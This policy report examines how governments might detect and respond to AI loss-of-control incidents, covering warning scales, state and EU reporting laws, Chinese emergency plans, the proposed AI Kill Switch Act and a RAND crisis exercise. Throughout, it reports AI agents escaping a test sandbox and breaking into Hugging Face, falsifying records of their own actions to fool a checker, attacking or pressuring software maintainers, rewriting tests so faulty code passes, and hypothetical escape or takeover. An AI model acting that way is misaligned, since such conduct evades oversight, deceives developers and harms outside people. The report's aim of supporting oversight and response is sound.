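Two of the government systems that IST names as models each use one kind of measure. The US cyber schema rates a single incident by its likely consequences, including those for public safety and the economy, and helps agencies identify incidents that need a coordinated national response. Britain's terrorism threat levels, which run from low to critical, show how likely an attack is nationwide, whether or not one has happened. Security staff use them to decide how much protection they need.

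It would probably help to rate AI incidents separately for harm and for how far the behaviour had developed. The July intrusion would rate fairly low for harm and higher for behaviour. The harm rating would guide the response to the incident, and the behaviour rating would inform decisions about whether to keep testing and selling models with the same tendencies. Hugging Face's staff needed the harm rating within hours, while regulators could have taken several weeks over the behaviour rating.

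Another option is to sort incidents by type. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other systems, breaking out of containment, full escape and infiltration of an organisation from inside. The first two have already happened and the other two remain hypothetical. A confirmed full escape would be a much clearer sign that emergency measures are needed than a third or fourth indicator, and officials would learn from it which kind of containment had failed.

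### Missing numbers and missing responses

IST gives no figures for "multiple" or "widespread", so people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether either term applies. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that a monitoring project, the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. That is "multiple", but it could be a tiny share of what agents did that month. The observatory uses "loss of control" loosely, to include systems that lied or ignored instructions. Publicity about the Hugging Face attack may also have led people to report incidents they would previously have ignored.

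A usable version could define "multiple" as confirmed incidents at three separate organisations within 90 days, and "widespread" as incidents at 50. Those numbers are arbitrary, but companies and governments could argue about them before an emergency. Requiring separate organisations would stop repeated tests at one company from raising the level on their own.

The scale also doesn't require anyone to act at any level. IST hopes it will help policymakers see when to pause and intervene, and promises in its February report to publish later work on ways to reduce the risk. US agencies have since published guidance that focuses on responses rather than warning levels. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for what it calls control incidents, in which agents take significant actions that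 nobody told them to take and that get past their operator's limits. The practices include shutting down the unwanted activity, verifying containment before restarting and notifying the government.

Joining the two would be fairly simple in principle. At Level 2, a developer could investigate and report. At Level 3, it could cut the affected model's access to outside systems until an independent reviewer had checked the containment. Government powers to order a shutdown could begin at Level 4. But the criteria would have to be fixed first, because under the present wording a link-shortening service could help trigger a shutdown order.

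The scale does not specify who should declare a level. In Britain, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the threat level for international terrorism using intelligence that the public cannot see. IST, by contrast, had to rely on what companies chose to disclose, and in August it was still asking what instructions OpenAI and Anthropic had given their agents. Whoever declares an AI level would need access to company records of this kind within days. They would also need a rule for lowering the level, which IST does not provide, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's withdrawal of its research model on 25 July should have changed the rating.

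### A warning that may come late

IST acknowledges that AI may escape control in ways nobody has thought to list as indicators, that systems may already be in wide use by the time the evidence reaches Level 4, and that they can act faster than people can respond. An emergency plan that waited for Level 4 would therefore probably start too late. The most useful trigger is Level 3, where isolation and a temporary halt can still work and a false alarm does relatively little harm.

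Acting at Level 3 still depends on detecting the incidents. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published on 3 December, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Tighter containment makes it harder for agents to escape, but is not by itself a way to detect escapes.

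A rating on the scale can miss incidents that haven't been discovered yet. IST published the scale a month after the January break-in, which Anthropic discovered only in August, so anyone who used the scale before then would have missed one of the most important incidents.

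## Incident-reporting laws and a test of their triggers

A government can act on a warning level only if it hears about incidents soon after they happen. The European Union and California already require AI developers to report serious incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Most of these duties apply only after people have died, been injured or lost a great deal of property.

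### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The American laws follow the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models, released or not, that were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York finalized its RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois passed SB 315 as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states use "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

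| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
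| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The ordinary report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised summaries. California and New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat.

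### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The duty to report depends on the term "critical safety incident", which all three states define in the same way.

| Kind of incident | Key wording | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without authorisation | "results in death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes, on a very large scale |
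| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| Deception | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | No |

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model's deception counts as a trigger only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". None of the laws defines "loss of control".

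A model that copied itself onto a stranger's machine, or that found a way to break a cipher, would not by that fact alone require a report. Small replicators would probably fall outside the laws altogether. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. The 27-billion-parameter model that spread through four countries in Palisade Research's demonstration would therefore have needed

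10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴

or about 600 trillion tokens of training data to count as a frontier model. That is far more than developers normally use for a model of that size.

### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include loss of control, and every item on it requires a harmful result, although a company can breach someone's rights before they suffer any further damage.

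The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, lists deadlines of 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. For infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough. The deadline for cybersecurity breaches is 5 days.

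European reports contain much more than American ones. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a timeline, the chain of events, the people affected, the corrective measures and a root-cause analysis. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason for a company to stay silent.

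### Checking the July intrusion clause by clause

Covino and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think the intrusion into Hugging Face likely fell below the reporting thresholds of all three states. Only California's law was in force in July 2026, but the three laws' definitions match, so the same test applies to each.

The weights clause does not apply. Neither company has reported that the agents took or altered a frontier model's weights, though they did copy code and data, and nobody was injured. The lack of an injury also rules out the loss-of-control clause, however "loss of control" is defined.

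The catastrophic-risk clause comes closer to applying. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, so their conduct fits the definition in two ways, but the scale of the harm does not fit. "Property" includes intangible property, so the copied code could count, yet nothing suggests losses anywhere near $1 billion. A lawyer might argue that the smaller harm to Hugging Face still resulted from a catastrophic risk. That reading is strained, because a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses comes true only when harm on that scale occurs.

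Only the deception clause could plausibly have required a report. Some agents falsified records of their own actions, mainly to fool an imagined checker that they took to be OpenAI's, so this was arguably deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

The law exempts evaluations only in its deception clause, and only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, tests hacking ability. Much of the press coverage assumed that the law exempts evaluations in general. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running.

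The intrusion probably falls below the threshold because the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious experiments, and most of the danger came from the hacking. Still, "materially" is not defined and a cautious company could reasonably have filed a report, so Covino and colleagues were right to write "likely".

California officials reached a firmer conclusion with less evidence. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI and METR did not publish their accounts of the falsified records until 16 days later. The state's Attorney General has announced an investigation.

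A duty to report would not have made the July disclosure any earlier. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and announced it the next day, before the deadlines under New York's 72-hour rule (23 July) and California's 15-day rule (4 August). Reporting would have helped much more if it had covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which responders noticed on 27 June. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 30 June, a week before OpenAI restarted the tests. Under a 15-day rule, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, the day after the agents breached Hugging Face.

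It is less clear whether the EU's reporting duties applied, because the duties in Article 55 begin once a company places a model on the market, and the research model behind most of the July attack was never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies this as a gap in the law. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so the gap does not cover the whole attack. The Code's 5-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the facts best, and counted from 20 July it would have expired on 25 July.

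The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can now demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An industry group quoted by Tech Policy Press called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

OpenAI has since reported a different incident to the Commission. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and posted about 18,000 messages to one another. The Next Web found no theft or measurable harm, and nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The Commission would not say when it received the report.

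### Attempts to lower the threshold

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which the State Senate passed in 2025, would probably have covered the events of July. Under that version, a "safety incident" needed only to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The examples included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a model escaping, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A spokesman for the bill's author told the Public Press that the definition could include events that had not yet led to harm. The final version replaced this definition with California's, which is narrower. It kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's, as Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

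On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as behaviour that "could bypass" an outside organisation's security and compromise its private data, so reporting would not depend on proof of harm. The amendment would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' break-ins to OpenAI's own systems in May and June, so the most useful early warnings would have stayed inside the company.

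Changing the definition may take new legislation in California. The state's Department of Technology must review SB 53 every year, but only its definitions of the models and developers it covers. New York's new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements on its own authority. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, stresses that how California carries out the law affects AI governance elsewhere. The copied definitions in New York and Illinois support this.

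### What the federal government asks for

Covino and colleagues found no federal duty to report incidents involving models that a company uses only internally. They recommend clarifying that a voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, which covers models before a planned release, also applies when a company starts using a model internally.

According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The White House showed companies the final text in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. One person involved described its definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". A company that wanted to comply would have to work from memory, and outsiders cannot check its conduct against the text. The guidance from NIST and the security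 agencies advises companies to notify the government of control incidents, but it is also voluntary.

No American rule now in force lets an official halt a model because of a report, but several bills in Congress would.

### Eight questions and three outcomes

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether rules like these would notice the incidents they are meant for. They wrote a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then tried it on ten cases. The work reflects the laws as they stood in April 2026, before the summer's break-ins became public. An assessor takes the criteria in order:

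1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of a model? Any of these means immediate escalation.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
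5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessor chooses one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate internationally, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A discarded incident can still be serious for the country where it happened.

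| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Condition for immediate escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Probably the near-miss criterion |
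| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Reported Israeli use of AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a violent user | Discard | AI not a cause of the violence |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked incidents, lasting damage across borders |
| Russian-linked websites' seeding of AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Linked incidents, lasting damage across borders |

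### Following one incident through

The coding agent case is the closest to loss of control. The agent proposed a change to a piece of software, and when the maintainer rejected it, the agent researched the maintainer and attacked them publicly. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. The paper lists the outcome as an alert, and applying its criteria to these facts shows how the case probably reached that level.

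AI clearly played a part, though the assessor could not be fully confident about how much, since a hidden operator might have ordered the attack. No exclusion applied. The crucial next step was to decide whether to escalate immediately, which the assessor would have done if the agent had acted against its developer's wishes and nobody could stop it. But nobody knew who the developer was or whether it had lost control, so the assessor had no basis for finding that this condition was met.

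The case then had to qualify by its consequences, and it met only the near-miss criterion. An agent that responds to a refusal by going after the person who refused could do much worse to someone else, and other agents may share the tendency, which is enough for an alert. The case was apparently the only one of its kind at the time, so there was nothing to group it with. The harm fell mainly on one person's reputation, well short of Level 4. The incident did not take several governments to contain, and it left no permanent damage in other countries.

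If investigators had traced the operator and found no instruction to attack anyone, the same behaviour might therefore have led to immediate escalation. The grouping step might also give a different result today. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, a Claude agent invented online identities to pressure another maintainer, and an assessor could now treat the two cases as a pattern.

### What ten cases can show

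Ten incidents are too few to measure how reliable the criteria are, and only one incident concerns loss of control. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and scored them, so the test had no independent check. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some steps differently and suggest group exercises with people from different organisations.

Some of the scores are open to question. People directed the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, so it is unclear which of the three conditions for immediate escalation it met. The paper also reports that the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity step because of grouping, yet neither reached Level 4 in any one category under the scale's numerical descriptions. The researchers seem to have relied on their own judgement where the scale was inadequate. They may have reached the right answer, but officials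 couldn't rely on reaching the same one.

The test also included no everyday faults, so it could show missed incidents but not how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. The flaws that Gomez and colleagues find in the laws are better supported, because anyone can check most of them by reading the texts.

### Rules that wait for harm

A developer may detect that someone has stolen its model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. If the law requires a report only after an injury, the developer may never learn that it has to file one. Gomez and colleagues would require reports before any harm when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. They note that only the deception clause in SB 53 currently applies without confirmed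 harm.

The problem is slightly worse than they describe. When someone takes a model's weights, SB 53's definition for reporting requires death or bodily injury. They quote the definition the law uses to protect whistleblowers, under which property damage is enough.

Their remedy comes from public health. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. The criteria for immediate escalation are modeled on this list.

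An "always notify" rule works well for smallpox because the disease no longer occurs naturally, so one case is alarming, and a laboratory can confirm it. Events on an AI list should likewise be rare in normal operation and quick to confirm. Theft of a frontier model's weights would qualify. "Loss of developer control" would not yet, because companies and officials could argue for weeks about whether it had happened. An agent's unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems would be easier to establish. A rule requiring notification of such entries would have covered the July intrusion as soon as OpenAI knew of it. It would also cover some minor cases, such as Claude's use of a flaw to run a calculation on a university's server, but a short notice would be enough for those. Notification commits nobody to an emergency response, so a false alarm would lead to little more than some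 paperwork.

### Incidents judged one at a time

The $1 billion threshold in the state laws applies to a single incident. If AI agents broke into a thousand companies and did $2 million of damage at each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single break-in would come near the threshold. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate Level 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues rate them together at Level 4 or 5.

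The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, makes them add together related incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues adapt this rule by looking for incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context, each within a set period. Anthropic's October cases would be a good candidate for grouping. An assessor would still need to see incidents at more than one company to find a pattern across the industry, and companies do not routinely pool that information.

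### Thresholds that are hard to test

During an emergency, a developer would struggle to apply the European category for breaches of fundamental rights. Its staff would have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what would breach each one and work out how a breach would appear in its data. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", in the American deception clause, is hard to apply for the same reason.

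The American thresholds for casualties and damage are easy to check but very high. A breach that exposed 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall below both. The financial rules use several moderate thresholds that a firm can check quickly, including more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries and losses above €100,000. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days, so it would have triggered a similar rule for AI on duration alone.

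### Harm with no beginning or end

Reporting laws are written as if every incident happens at a particular time, but some harms are lasting conditions spread over many people. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such a condition has no first day from which to count a 72-hour reporting deadline. If the condition itself triggers escalation, the alert never ends, and if it doesn't, officials may never respond to a serious problem.

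Banks face a similar difficulty with fraud, which never falls to zero. They compare losses with a normal level and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose that companies first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and finally decide which changes would require a report. Agreement on categories needs to come first because OpenAI's figure and Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment" in conversations describe overlapping but different things, and nobody can combine them yet. A tolerance could also suit agents' everyday cheating, where a change in the rate is more informative than the number of cases.

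Even a well-designed trigger works only if someone notices the event. Developers usually see the danger first but have the least incentive to report it, which is the researchers' main argument for a legal duty to do so. Sometimes no developer sees the pattern. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists had to uncover some of the influence campaigns.

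Reports from victims and outside researchers can be just as important as those from developers. Hugging Face announced the July attack three days before OpenAI's own alert, and outside researchers found the German wiki. All three state laws allow members of the public to report a critical safety incident, but the agencies must review developers' reports and only "may" review reports from anyone else.

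## Emergency plans and powers in China and the United States

Officials need authority to act on an incident report. China's general emergency system now includes AI. American officials have strong powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, and several bills would add one specifically for AI.

### China's four phases

China's National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security beside earthquakes and epidemics and calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of such dangers. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as evidence that the authorities are thinking about catastrophes as well as faulty software. The researchers define an AI catastrophe as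 an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any disaster into four phases. Zhang and colleagues suggest what each could involve for AI.

| Phase | Purpose | Possible measures for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make emergencies less likely and plan for them | Capability thresholds with safeguards for each; direct channels between companies and officials |
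| Monitoring and early warning | Detect an emergency early | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; cloud providers watching for AI that copies itself |
| Response and rescue | Contain the emergency and limit harm | Suspending access to a dangerous model, including inside the company |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Investigations that don't assign blame; rehearsals based on past incidents and near misses |

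In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

A formal state of emergency is a separate and much more drastic step. Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the national legislature can declare one for the whole country or a province, and the State Council, China's cabinet, can declare one for part of a province. Officials handle most disasters under the ordinary emergency law instead.

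Zhang and colleagues mostly list response measures that AI companies and cloud providers would take themselves. This leaves open who would compel an unwilling company to act, and on what evidence.

Chinese regulators have already moved quickly against an AI agent. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through technology companies and local governments. The country's cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or essential business data. Central regulators then restricted its use at state-owned firms and government agencies. This is only weak evidence of how they would handle a private developer in a crisis, because the danger was far from catastrophic and the state controls the organisations they restricted.

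### Adding company thresholds to the Chinese system

Chinese developers of many public AI services must already register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. The assessment covers 31 risks, including banned content, discrimination and unfair commercial practices. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a requirement that each company have a safety policy like those of Western developers, with several capability thresholds beyond its current model's abilities and a planned response for each. The model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risks.

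The proposal is practical because it uses an existing approval process. A company without a policy could not launch. But approval at launch gives regulators little control over models still in development, and the model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face had not been released. To cover a similar case, regulators would need to require the policy before training or internal use.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework in July 2025 that sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's development or release.

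Voluntary promises have a poor record. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Eight had not done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote, including all three Chinese signatories they checked. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that governments should make such policies compulsory.

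They also acknowledge that thresholds work best against dangers people have thought to test for, and that companies may underreport. Their proposal covers only the first two phases, and they compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. China would therefore still need separate rules for an emergency that had already begun.

### What American officials can already do

Around June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This shows that the government can stop a release quickly under existing law. But export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign users, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a model causing trouble inside its developer's own American datacentre.

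Other emergency powers have similar gaps. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions after declaring a national emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close telephone and cable facilities during a war or threat of war. That might help isolate a self-replicating AI, but it would also cut off everyone else on the network. Congress did not write either law to make a company stop running a particular model and prove that it had stopped.

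The White House has also put informal pressure on developers. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in October, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The group has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration in effect already expects developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Informal arrangements can start quickly, but they can also change or end depending on who is in office.

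Legal authority would not solve the problems that Somani and colleagues found in 2025:

- **Detection:** Governments and developers disagreed about which abilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs to trust. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks.
- **Escalation:** Companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to raising the alarm.
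- **Containment:** Firewalls and malware detection were essential but might not be enough.

Reporting laws and the voluntary federal guidance have since narrowed the gap in detection, but not the one in escalation.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed a more direct power in July 2026. They announced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill's text dates from 13 July, before the public knew of the attack. Lieu argues that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (quoted in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, on his office's website).

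The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require some companies to keep a working means of shutting down their AI systems. It would apply to companies that sell access to a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from that system.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four things had happened:

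- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The Secretary would act through the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

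The government would then verify the shutdown through an audit, an inspection or technical data. Such a check would have been useful in late July, when OpenAI's staff mistakenly reported that its research models were off.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

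The bill's trigger is very broad. A customer's coding agent that rewrites a test so that faulty code passes has arguably pursued an unintended goal, which makes the incident a "loss-of-control scenario". But the trigger is also too narrow, because it excludes all conduct during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the exclusion covered the entire attack.

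The government could reply that the test covered only what happened inside the sandbox. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this argument because it refers to a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models, because it describes a covered company as one that makes the technology available to others. Congress could solve both problems by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment and explicitly covering models in internal use.

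### Other proposals in Congress

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. According to Hashim and colleagues, both would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

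Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which leaked in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill's powers would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now.

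| Proposal | What allows the government to act | Who decides | Strongest measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Complete shutdown | Introduced in the House |
| MONITOR Act | A developer's application to release a model | New Commerce regulator | Blocking the release | Introduced in the Senate |
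| SAFE AI Act | Evidence that a model is dangerous | New Commerce regulator | Blocking the model or limiting the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | At least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake | Commerce Department | Stopping a model | Leaked draft |

A licensing requirement could keep a dangerous model off the market before any incident occurs. It would be less useful against a model that escapes during testing, before its developer has applied for a licence. Evaluators inside the company would have a better chance of noticing such an escape. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would begin in about June 2028.

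None of these proposals is law. In September Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of three AI bills then before Congress. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue". California may act separately. In November officials there proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

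### Acting before the cause is known

All these powers depend on officials knowing that an AI system is to blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested what might happen if they didn't. The researchers ran the same two-hour scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. The 50 players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. Seven were current or former senior US officials, 10 were current or former government staff and 33 were analysts.

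In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they do not communicate.

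The players found that the right response depended on who or what was behind the attack, which they did not know. If China had launched it, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would want China in an international coalition. If the cause was a rogue AI, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

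They therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating datacentres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Hugging Face did something similar on a small scale in July when it shut out its attackers a week before learning whose agents they were.

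Even these measures require preparation, and the players found serious gaps:

- They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down selected machines without shutting down all of them.
- They could not estimate the wider social and economic effects of their own emergency measures.
- The government could not analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly without help from the companies that employ most of the experts.
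- They lacked trustworthy communications, backups for essential services and an established channel to China for discussing a rogue AI.

In two of the runs, players also discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

Four short exercises cannot show how likely such a crisis is or which response would work. The third group had no current or former senior officials, and nine of its twelve players were junior analysts. The scenario gave players a definite answer after a week, but a real investigation might not provide one. The finding about conflicting responses is still convincing because it follows from the choices themselves and because players raised the question of responsibility in every run.

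### Hostile systems and accidents

Officials who establish that AI is the cause still have to decide what kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher distinguishes between deliberate escalation for hostile systems and automatic circuit breakers for accidents, and the choice between them also affects who needs authority. Companies could install many circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, while a plan to escalate against a hostile system would need approval at the national security level.

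Gruetzemacher sorts hostile incidents by how capable the AI system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A weak system that has not spread is a nuisance. Fairly simple replicators may be much harder to remove once they have spread across many household devices. The worst case is a capable system that is deeply embedded and has prepared for attempts to contain it.

Speed also matters for accidents, since breakers suit events that unfold within minutes. Gruetzemacher's category of accidents also includes the gradual loss of human skills and oversight as people depend more on AI. Breakers seem poorly suited to this loss, since it takes years and no single event would trip a breaker.

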